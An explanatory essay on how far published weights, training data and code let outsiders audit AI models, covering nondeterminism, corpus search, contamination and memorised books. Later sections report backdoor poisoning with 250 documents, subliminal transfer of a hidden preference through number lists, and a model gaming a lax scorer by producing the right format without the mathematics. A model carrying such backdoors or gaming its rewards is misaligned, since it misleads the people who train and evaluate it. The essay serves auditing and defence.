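# What Published Weights and Training Data Reveal About AI Systems, and What They Do Not

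## What a model release contains and what "probabilistic" means

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models differ in how much they publish about them. Some let the public send questions to a model on the company's servers and publish little else. Others publish the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine what the model computes from its input. Anyone with the necessary hardware can then run a copy. A few developers also publish the training data and the programs they used. Outsiders can use this material to audit a model, which means examining the model or its developer against a stated question or standard. It is less clear how much such an audit can establish.

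In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2024) accept that published data and documentation help auditors. But they argue that, because AI systems are probabilistic, nobody can learn from weights, code and documentation exactly how a model will perform in a given context, why a particular outcome occurs, or which "emergent" properties (unplanned abilities and traits) to expect. This claim is independent of the main conclusion of the *Nature* article, which is mostly about industrial power and concludes that openness alone does not loosen the concentration of power in AI.

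The remark's three denials, about prediction, explanation and anticipation, could be right even if the one reason given for them is wrong. If chance is the obstacle, further disclosure will do little, and an auditor should collect more samples of the model's behaviour. Further disclosure might help a good deal if the obstacle is something else.

### What developers can publish

A model release can include much more than weights. One example is Apertus 1.5, a pair of language models with 8 and 70 billion weights from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The paper *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the full release, which includes the weights needed to run the models and the code used to prepare the data, train the models and test them. The team also lists every training dataset with its version and licence. All the datasets are open to download,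 and the team released those it assembled itself.

The release also contains checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments in training. Apertus has a separate checkpoint for each stage of the later training, in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a model that follows instructions. An outsider can ask the checkpoints from before and after a stage the same question to see what that stage changed. Finally, the release contains documentation, which is what the developer writes about the model, such as model cards (short descriptions of a model and its tests), data summaries and test reports. The Apertus team also includes a charter of the principles that guided the last part of training.

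Most developers who publish weights release much less than this. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open source software licences, notes that a release of weights alone leaves out the training code, the training data and the intermediate checkpoints. Its own standard for "open source AI" requires the dataset only where the law allows its release, and treats checkpoints as desirable but optional. A model can therefore meet that standard while its training data stays private. The stricter term "fully open model" means a model published with its weights, training data, code and training recipe. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever else the developer withholds.

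The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges releases on a scale that starts with models a company keeps entirely to itself. The table below follows the upper part of that scale, with some newer examples. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 among current models without open weights. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model trained on hardware from the chip maker AMD, with checkpoints from every major training stage. An API, in the first two rows, is a connection that lets other people's programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers.

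| Release | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only, through an API | Send inputs and receive outputs | Claude 4 (Anthropic, 2025), Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train the model further on their own examples, on the developer's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) |
| Open-weight | Download the weights and run them on their own machines | DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek, 2025), gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) |
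| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Also inspect the data and code, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience, 2022) |
| Fully open | Inspect, rerun and change every part | Instella-MoE (AMD, 2026), Apertus 1.5 (2026) |

The categories are less distinct than they look in a table. Apertus 1.5 has a permissive licence, but anyone who downloads the two finished models must first agree to an acceptable-use policy, so it falls somewhere between the last two rows. That hardly matters to an auditor. The difference between an open-weight release and a fully open one matters much more, because only the fully open release gives the auditor a record of how people made the model as well as the finished model.

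### What access an auditor gets

Auditors describe levels of access to a system with terms that come partly from software security. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives the definitions that most later discussion uses. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also read and change the weights and see the internal values they produce as the model runs. Grey-box access covers the many levels in between, such as when a company reveals the probabilities behind each word of a reply but not the weights. The paper also coins the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how people built and deployed the system, such as training data, source code, documentation and internal test results.

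An auditor who can only query a model can run test questions or try to prompt it into misbehaving. White-box access adds gradients, which measure how much the output would shift if each internal number changed slightly. A computer can use gradients to search for harmful inputs far more efficiently than a person can by guessing. White-box access also allows fine-tuning, a short period of extra training that can bring out dormant abilities, but it does not let an auditor examine how the developer chose the data. That requires outside-the-box access, as Casper and colleagues explain.

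So an open-weight release gives everyone white-box access but may give them almost no outside-the-box access. A private arrangement can provide more or less access than either kind of public release. For example, a company might let a hired auditor run any analysis on a closed model but not copy the weights. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. When they wrote in early 2024, the voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary systems had, as far as the public knew, relied mainly on black-box access.

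Audits can also differ in whether they examine a model or a system. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A deployed system is the model together with the instructions, filters, tools and servers through which people use it. Someone who queries it sees only the combined result and cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter. Downloading the weights lets an auditor examine the model alone, but not the rest of the system through which most people will use it.

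### A model small enough to work by hand

Consider an invented example, a hospital that estimates the chance that a patient will be readmitted within thirty days. Its model has three weights. The first, −3, applies to everybody. The second, 0.5, applies once for each admission in the past year. The third, 1, applies to patients who live alone. The hospital adds up whatever applies, calls the total z, and converts z into a probability with the logistic function:

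p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A patient with two earlier admissions who lives with family gets z = −3 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −2, so p = 1 / (1 + 7.39), or about 12 per cent. A patient with four earlier admissions who lives alone gets z = −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, and p is exactly 50 per cent.

Once the hospital publishes the three weights, anyone can work out any patient's score with a pocket calculator. They can also see the reason for a score. The second patient's z, for example, is higher by 2, half from the extra admissions and half from living alone. The model's behavior is also predictable, because each further admission multiplies the odds of return by e^0.5, about 1.65, for every patient.

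This model outputs only probabilities, but it calculates them without any randomness, so the same patient gets the same score every time. If the hospital had only one follow-up nurse and tossed a coin to choose between two patients scored at 50 per cent, the coin toss would be the only random step.

Even with this model, the hospital can find out only from its records whether half of the patients who score 50 per cent come back, because that depends on the patients. Nor can anybody tell from the number 0.5 which past cases it came from. If "how a model will perform" means how often it will be right in a new place, Widder and colleagues are correct even about a model with three weights, but for a reason unrelated to randomness in the model.

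### From a prompt to a word

A language model does the same general kind of arithmetic on a far larger scale. Instella-3B, a fully open model from AMD with 3 billion weights, is a convenient example because *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives all its dimensions. Suppose a user types the beginning of a sentence.

1. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a fixed list of 50,304. Each token enters the model as its number on that list.
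2. For each token the model looks up a row of 2,560 numbers. The lookup table is part of the weights and by itself holds about 129 million of them (50,304 × 2,560).
3. The rows pass through 36 layers. In each layer an operation called attention mixes into every row some of the content of the rows before it, in proportions that the model calculates from the rows themselves. It does this 32 times in parallel, with different weights. A further operation then works on each row separately, expanding it to 6,912 numbers and reducing it to 2,560 again.
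4. After the last layer, the model multiplies the row of the final token by another table of weights. The result is 50,304 scores, one for each token that could come next.
5. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. These are the next-token distribution: the probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token, given the text so far.
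6. The computer draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and goes back to the second step.

A small example shows how the last two steps work. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to those powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives probabilities of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. The computer then generates a number between 0 and 1. A number up to 0.665 selects the first token, one above that and up to 0.910 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third. If the number is 0.70, the computer adds the second token to the text even though the first was more likely, and every later step builds on it.

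Developers can adjust how random the draw is with a setting called temperature. The model divides the scores by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the first token's probability rises to 87 per cent. At a temperature of zero, by convention, the computer skips the draw and takes the token with the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding.

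The design involves no chance until the fifth step. The weights and the context (everything the model is given before it answers, including instructions, earlier turns and tool results) determine all 50,304 probabilities, just as the hospital's three weights determine a patient's score. When there are only two candidate tokens and one has a score of zero, softmax reduces to the hospital's formula.

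### Four meanings of "probabilistic"

People who call these systems probabilistic may mean any of four things. These meanings differ in whether chance is involved, when it is involved, and what an auditor can do about it.

In the most familiar sense of "probabilistic", the model picks each token by a random draw, which is why the same question to a chatbot can bring different answers. An auditor with the weights can calculate the odds of a given reply. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.665 and the next a probability of 0.9, the chance of that two-token reply is their product, about 60 per cent. An auditor who can only query the model must estimate the chance from repeated trials. Greedy decoding removes the randomness, and reusing the same random seed, the starting value from which a computer generates its supposedly random numbers, repeats the same draws.

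If "exactly how a model will perform" means which reply it will give next, sampling does make that unpredictable. Auditors usually want to know how often a model will do something, such as recommend a dangerous dose. The model could word that recommendation in countless ways, so auditors cannot add up the probabilities of every wording. Instead, they have to sample replies and count. Statisticians have long known how accurate such counts are. For a behaviour that occurs in 10 per cent of replies to a given question, a thousand independent draws give an estimate with a standard error of about one percentage point.

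Rounding is a less obvious source of variation. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, and this makes the order of an addition matter. Take a machine that keeps four significant digits and has to add 1000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 1000 + 0.4 is 1000.4, which it rounds to 1000, and the second 0.4 disappears in the same way:

(1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 1000

If it adds the small numbers first, they survive as 0.8, and 1000.8 rounds up:

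1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 1001

Real machines keep more digits, but a language model performs an enormous number of additions. Engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines added just eight numbers, whose true total is zero, in ten thousand random orders and got 102 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025).

Such differences are usually far too small to change the output. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how they can change it when two candidate tokens have almost equal scores. Rounding puts the other token on top, and the two texts can differ from that token onwards. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that this can happen under greedy decoding too, so a temperature of zero does not guarantee identical replies.

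The reason the order of addition varies is disputed. Thinking Machines attributes it mainly to the way servers batch requests, because the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. The usual explanation is that graphics chips do many sums at once and combine the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines rejects this for running language models, because when it repeated one large matrix multiplication a thousand times on such a chip, every result was identical to the last bit. On the batching account, a user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service. This looks like chance to the user, who can't tell how busy the server is, but the server would produce the same outputs again from the same set of requests. An auditor who runs downloaded weights can hold the batch size constant or use software that adds in the same order regardless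 of batch size, but an auditor who queries someone else's server can't do either.

Training also involves randomness. Developers start from random weights and feed in the data in a shuffled order, and the computer repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the text that actually came next more probable. A different random seed changes the starting weights or the order of the data, so the run ends with different weights. Liu and colleagues made use of this by running the second stage of Instella's initial training, on 58 billion tokens, three times with different seeds and merging the three sets of weights into the model they released.

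The randomness in training ends before anyone downloads the model. The weights are then fixed, and an auditor examining them does not need to know what another seed would have produced. The seed matters when asking whether an oddity in the model comes from the data or from chance, or whether someone who repeats the training will get the same weights. It also matters to a developer predicting what the next model will be able to do, because that training run has not happened yet.

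The remaining meaning of "probabilistic" concerns where a model's behavior comes from, and it doesn't involve chance. Bengio and colleagues describe models that learn tasks from data "instead of relying on hand-written instructions". In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and an auditor with the source code can look them up. Instella learned when to refuse a request and how to finish a proof through training, and what it learned is spread over 3 billion numbers. The hospital may also have learned its weights from data, but a person chose and named the inputs, so it is clear what the weight of 0.5 means. The 2,560 numbers in one of Instella's rows have no names, so their meaning isn't obvious.

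Instella becomes as repeatable as the hospital's score when it is run with greedy decoding on one machine with a constant batch size, so the same context always brings the same reply. Yet an auditor who wants to know its reply to a new question still has to run it, and cannot run it on everything, because the number of possible contexts of 4,096 tokens, the longest Instella-3B takes, has more than 19,000 digits. The reply still comes without a legible reason, and its repeatability doesn't show what a larger model trained in the same way will be able to do. All three of the denials by Widder and colleagues therefore remain open questions even without randomness. They may have meant "probabilistic" as the opposite of software with written rules. In that case the word is a poor choice, because it suggests that more samples would help, when a thousand runs on one question would return the same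 reply.

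## Searching published training data

A fully open release includes the text that the model learned from, so an auditor can check it directly for test questions, private records or illegal material. But there is too much text to read in full. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of fully open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose first training stage used a mix of about 6 trillion tokens. One person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 30,000 years to read it. Auditors therefore rely on search indexes, automatic classifiers and random samples, which all miss different things.

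### Looking up a phrase

Auditors often only want to know whether a phrase appears in the corpus, and how many times. Reading through trillions of tokens for each question would be far too slow. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that avoids this by sorting the corpus once, in advance.

The sorted list is called a suffix array. A suffix is the stretch of text from some position to the end, so a corpus of nine words has nine suffixes. Take the corpus "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran". In alphabetical order its suffixes are:

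| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | and the dog ran |
| 2 | 5 | cat and the dog ran |
| 3 | 8 | dog ran |
| 4 | 2 | dog saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 5 | 9 | ran |
| 6 | 3 | saw the cat and the dog ran |
| 7 | 4 | the cat and the dog ran |
| 8 | 7 | the dog ran |
| 9 | 1 | the dog saw the cat and the dog ran |

The suffix array stores only the middle column, since the suffixes are already in the text: 6, 5, 8, 2, 9, 3, 4, 7, 1. Suffixes that begin with the same words sort next to each other, so every occurrence of "the dog" falls in one block, here ranks 8 and 9. The count is the length of the block, 9 − 8 + 1 = 2. The numbers stored at those ranks, 7 and 1, are the word positions where the phrase begins, so the auditor can find and read the passages.

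The program finds the block by comparing the phrase with the middle entry of the list, keeping the half that the phrase must be in, and repeating. Finding each end of the block takes only about 40 halvings in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens.

Liu and colleagues' index uses 2 bytes for each token and 5 for its entry in the suffix array. The index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine built it in two days. Counting how often a phrase occurs took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase. The team indexed four open corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens and opened a public search page.

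The search matches exact wording, so it misses translations and paraphrases. An auditor can search for a known phone number, but has no exact string to search for when checking whether the corpus contains any private phone numbers. A match can also be ambiguous. If a sentence from a test appears in the corpus, the test may have leaked, or both may be quoting the same famous line.

### Classifiers and random samples

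When auditors don't know the wording to search for, they can run a classifier, a program that sorts documents or images into categories such as "contains a face" or "hate speech". In a large corpus, even a classifier with a low error rate makes many mistakes. Suppose a corpus of 10 billion documents contains 1,000 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 99 per cent of the harmful documents and wrongly flags one harmless document in a thousand would flag 990 harmful documents and about 10 million harmless ones. Somebody checking the flagged documents by hand would have to open roughly 10,000 for every harmful one. A stricter setting would flag fewer documents but would usually miss more of the harmful ones.

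Random samples work well for anything common. If 1 per cent of documents are in Portuguese, a sample of 100,000 will give that share with a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. For the harmful documents in the example, the same sample is nearly useless. Each draw misses them with probability 1 − 1/10,000,000, so the chance that all 100,000 draws miss them is

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99

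Ninety-nine per cent of samples of 100,000 documents would contain no harmful ones. An auditor would have to draw about 30 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one that is harmful. If a sample of 100,000 contains none, the auditor can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 documents are harmful, so this corpus could still contain about 300,000 of them.

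### Illegal images and private records

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that a small fraction of the links in LAION-5B led to child sexual abuse material, although LAION, the non-profit organisation behind the dataset, had filtered them for illegal content before release. LAION-5B is a dataset for training image generators, with more than 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web and their captions. Developers trained the Stable Diffusion image generators on parts of it.

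Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several methods to find abuse images. He compared hashes, which are short codes computed from a file, with the hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if one bit of the file changes, so it finds only identical copies. A perceptual hash is based on how the picture looks, so a resized copy still matches. Neither can find abuse images that haven't already been listed. To find those, he used classifiers and nearest-neighbour queries, which retrieve the entries most similar to a given one. Outside parties then verified the new candidates.

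The search found more than 3,000 suspected instances, about a third of them confirmed, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse*. The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) reported that the search covered some 32 million entries. That is about half of one per cent of the dataset, so the rest may well have contained more. If 3,000 was the true total, the rate was one in two million, and a random sample of 100,000 entries would have contained none about 95 per cent of the time.

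LAION withdrew the dataset that month. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, which it produced with the Stanford group and child protection organisations in Britain and Canada (LAION, 2024). According to 404 Media, LAION removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that outside parties had confirmed in the Stanford study. The Decoder notes that many of those links were probably dead already. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new version and delete the links that LAION removed. Publication made both the discovery and the repair possible, but the repair did not change the weights of image generators that developers had already trained on the old version.

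DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, contains 12.8 billion image-caption pairs taken from web snapshots dated 2014 to 2022. For *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), Hong, Hutson and colleagues searched it for personal information. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show people's résumés.

The people who compiled CommonPool tried to protect privacy by running a face detector over the images so that the download program could blur the faces. In their own test, the detector found 90.5 per cent of the real faces (its recall), and 75.9 per cent of the things it marked were faces (its precision). Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed real faces in at least 100 million images. Users can also turn the blurring off, and the published coordinates show where the detected faces are.

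A modest random sample would have revealed that the blurring had failed. At a rate of one image in 128, a thousand random images would include about eight with an unblurred face. Résumés are much rarer. The study's minimum estimate is about one image in 94,000, and at that rate a random sample of 100,000 images would have about a one-in-three chance of containing none.

Hong and colleagues accept that personal data in a dataset may not be extractable from a model trained on it. Extraction depends on memorisation, in which the model's weights store text that the model can reproduce closely. The researchers audit the dataset all the same, because one dataset can be used to train many models. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, and since companies often don't disclose their training data, outsiders can't say which commercial models used them.

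### Test questions in the training data

The Olmo 3 team looked for contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data, and measured its effect on the model. Contamination can make a model look more capable than it is.

Their program, called decon, checks each document at regular intervals for short runs of tokens that also occur in a test. When it finds one, it counts how many neighbouring runs on either side also match, and discards the document if the count exceeds a threshold. Ettinger and colleagues applied it mainly to midtraining, a 100-billion-token stage that follows the main training, because earlier research suggested that models memorise most strongly near the end of training. Getting the matching right took several attempts. A report from the first version that the data was free of test material would have been wrong, because a preprocessing fault let through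 one reading test, SQuAD v2, and the program mishandled another, DROP, in which short questions refer to a longer passage.

Much of the contamination came from datasets that other developers had published, such as Flan and Nemotron. The team often found complete test or validation sets, with the original questions inserted into templates. The program removed more than 60,000 training examples from DROP alone.

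The team then trained one model on the cleaned 100 billion tokens and another on a matched mix that still had the leaks. The model trained with the leaks scored substantially higher on DROP, SQuAD and Minerva, a set of mathematics problems. The difference may exaggerate the effect of memorising answers, because the cleaning also removed ordinary practice questions of the same type. On other tests the leaks made no difference. For example, both models scored close to zero on a set of LeetCode programming problems, even though one had trained on them.

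All of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, had leaked into the data, yet the model trained on the cleaned data did better on it. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing, and they attribute it to the leaked copies having a different format from the test. An auditor who found all of GSM8K in the corpus could reasonably, but wrongly, have discounted the model's score.

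Only the comparison of the two training runs showed this, and that comparison required the data, the code and a lot of computing. Liu and colleagues on the Instella team point out that contamination is difficult to audit in models whose developers keep their data private.

### A preference hidden in numbers

The unwanted text in GSM8K was easy to see and did not raise the score. But a model can also pick up a trait from data that has no visible connection to that trait, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning.

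Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, explain the design and repeat it with open-weight models. They instruct a model, the "teacher", to love a certain animal, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A filter removes every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators. They use 10,000 of the remaining replies to fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model that never gets the instruction about the animal. They then ask the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal is, 100 times each. Searching the 10,000 lists for "wolf" would find nothing, and a person reading them would see only numbers.

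The effect can be large. Before training, the model Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training, the rate depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. The system prompts in the table give only the model's role as a helpful assistant, its name (Qwen or ChatGPT) and its creator.

| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Answers that mention a wolf |
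|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 50.4% |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 19.9% |
| Qwen | None | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 95.7% |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 0.7% |

So an auditor who tested the last of these students only under the name Qwen would conclude that the numbers had, if anything, made it less likely to mention wolves, although the same model mentions them almost every time under the name ChatGPT.

The effect also depends on the method of fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them:

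W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

Here W₀ is a table of the model's weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. Their width is r (the "rank"), and α sets the size of the correction. For a table of 2,560 by 2,560 weights, about 6.6 million numbers, a rank of 8 leaves only 40,960 numbers to train. With the Qwen prompt in both training and testing, wolves appeared in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When the team trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared. The ranks that produced the effect differed by animal, and it never appeared for dolphins or in another model, Llama 3.1.

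Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Their conclusion is convincing for the open-weight models they tested, but it is harder to extend to the original experiments. In those, Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model, so outsiders cannot check whether LoRA also explains those results.

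Randomness has a minor influence on the effect but doesn't account for it. The preference for cats passed on best when the teacher used greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. For eagles, a higher temperature worked better, and the random seed used to generate the numbers mattered much more than the seed used in training.

The data contains the signal, but people can't find it by reading. Nief and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues (2025), who traced the effect to a small number of tokens at which the teacher and the student would have predicted different digits. The effect vanished when they left those tokens out of training. Someone who runs both models over the lists can therefore locate the tokens that carry the preference, which is a reason to publish the teacher's weights along with its text.

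### A few hundred documents among millions

Cloud and colleagues produced their effect deliberately, but they had to control the whole fine-tuning set to do it. An outsider who wants to tamper with a model may control only a few web pages. Researchers used to assume that such an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to corrupt.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model produced gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor,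 while 100 were not. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. The team trained every configuration with three random seeds and got similar results.

This makes random samples less reliable for finding poisoned documents as the corpus grows. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the smallest model trained on about 12 million of them, and a random sample of 100,000 would include at least one poisoned document 88 per cent of the time. For the largest model, which trained on about 260 million documents, the chance falls to 9 per cent. If 250 poisoned documents still sufficed in a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, which nobody has tested, the chance would be 0.4 per cent.

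A classifier that detects gibberish might do better, and an auditor who suspected a particular trigger could use an index to count its occurrences in milliseconds. Neither would help much against a backdoor made of ordinary-looking text with an unknown trigger. Souly and colleagues also cite an attack by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) in which the model learns prompts and responses that never occur in the corpus.

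Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more than 250 documents. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive the later stages of training. When they poisoned the fine-tuning data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even with a hundred times as much clean data.

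### Training data that a model wrote

The searches described above cover text that existed before training began. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from text that it writes during training. The developer gives it a set of problems, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training then makes the high-scoring attempts more probable.

An auditor who reads only the problems can't tell what the developer rewarded. If the scoring program for a mathematics problem accepted any number in the right format, the model could learn to produce the format and ignore the mathematics, and the problems would not reveal this. The training data for this stage therefore has to include the whole environment, meaning the problems, the scoring and any tools that respond to the model. A full record would also contain the model's attempts and their scores. Rerunning the training is a poor substitute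 because the model samples its attempts at random, and those attempts affect the final weights. A new run will produce different attempts unless the seeds and the arithmetic match.

Fully open releases now cover a good part of this. For Olmo 3, the material looks like this:

| Stage | What the model learns from | What the release contains |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly web pages and scientific papers | The mix of 6 trillion tokens and the pool of 9 trillion behind it |
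| Midtraining | Mathematics, code, questions and answers, worked reasoning | The mix of 100 billion tokens and a pool of 2 trillion |
| Long-context extension | Long scientific documents, some with added exercises, and midtraining data | The mix and a pool of 640 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example replies | The examples |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of better and worse replies | The pairs |
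| Reinforcement learning | The model's own scored attempts | The problems, the training code and logs |

The release also includes checkpoints from every stage. Ettinger and colleagues give a good reason for publishing all the stages together. They cite studies in which meaningless rewards raised a model's test scores as much as correct ones did, because the midtraining data already contained the test questions. Anyone who looked only at the reinforcement learning would have credited it with the improvement. The team therefore released a separate set of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, on problems the team had checked against the earlier training data.

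Published training data can include text written by other models, which raises a different difficulty. The Olmo 3 team used Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to rewrite web pages about mathematics, producing 5.6 billion tokens. The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini to write worked reasoning for mathematics and programming tasks, and GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Instella's training data also includes 28.5 million tokens of mathematics problems that its developers generated with a Qwen model.

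Anyone can inspect all of this text, and the Olmo 3 team has published many of the prompts that produced it. But OpenAI has published neither the weights nor the training data of GPT-4.1, so an auditor can read what GPT-4.1 wrote for Olmo 3 but can't investigate where its habits came from. It is unknown whether any hidden trait would pass from GPT-4.1 to Olmo 3 through this text. In the experiments by Nief and colleagues, the teacher and the student were copies of one model, whereas GPT-4.1 and Olmo 3 are different models. For the exercises in the long-context stage, the team used its own earlier model, Olmo 2, whose training data is public, so an auditor can also examine what that model learned from.

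## Inferring unpublished training data from the weights

Most open-weight models come without their training data, so an auditor can't search it as they could with Olmo 3. But training leaves traces in the weights, and some of them show what the model learned from. The clearest trace is memorised text, which an auditor can test for one passage at a time. Other traces are detectable only in statistics over many documents.

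### Memorised passages

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model has memorised a page of a novel. They could prompt it with the start of the page and see what it writes, but with the weights they can calculate the odds instead. They run the real text through the model once and note, at each position, the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next. The product is the chance that the model would continue the opening with exactly the right words. For a continuation of fifty tokens:

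p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.98, the passage's probability, p, is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. At 0.9 per token, p is only 0.5 per cent, and at 0.5 it is less than one in a quadrillion. A long passage therefore has a high probability only if every token's probability is close to 1.

If the model has a 0.1 per cent chance of producing the passage on each attempt, an auditor without the weights would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

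Short matches are weak evidence of memorisation, because a good model can complete many common phrases that it never memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) puts the usual minimum at 50 tokens, roughly 37 words. The paper also separates memorisation from extraction. Memorisation is a property of the weights, while extraction happens when the model outputs the memorised text, so a model can store a passage that nobody manages to extract.

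### Books in open-weight models

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this calculation to 200 books and 14 models. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several developers, including Meta, are known to have used. The team moved a 100-token window through each book, ten characters at a time, and calculated the chance that a model, given the first 50 tokens, would produce the last 50. They assumed a common sampling method that draws each token from the 40 most probable.

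A passage counted as extracted if its chance was at least 0.1 per cent. A book's coverage is the share of its text, counted in characters, that falls inside at least one such passage. The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

| Model | Book | Chance of at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
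|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books, like *Sandman Slim*, showed little memorisation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6 per cent of passages on average across Books3, but it had memorised a few books, such as *1984*, almost completely. Model size explains only part of the variation. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B but 4 and 6 per cent for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

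The team also tried to recover the whole Harry Potter book. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, a method without random draws that keeps several likely continuations at each step. The model produced a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages. Apart from inserted chapter headings, every later prompt contained only text the model had already written.

To check the method for false alarms, the team ran it on four books published in 2025, after Meta had finished collecting Llama's training data. For *Great Big Beautiful Life*, Llama had less than a one in a quadrillion chance of reproducing any passage, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations. The team also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training data excluded whole copyrighted books. It could complete text in four places in one book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, including lines from the King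 James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama. A memorised passage therefore shows that the passage was in the training data, but it may have come from a quotation. To conclude that the developer used the book itself, an auditor needs matches from many parts of it that others are unlikely to have quoted.

The lack of a match is even weaker evidence about the training data. All the models in the table trained on Books3, which contains *Sandman Slim*, yet the test finds almost none of the book in any of them. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prompts to nearly 80 per cent with 800-token prompts.

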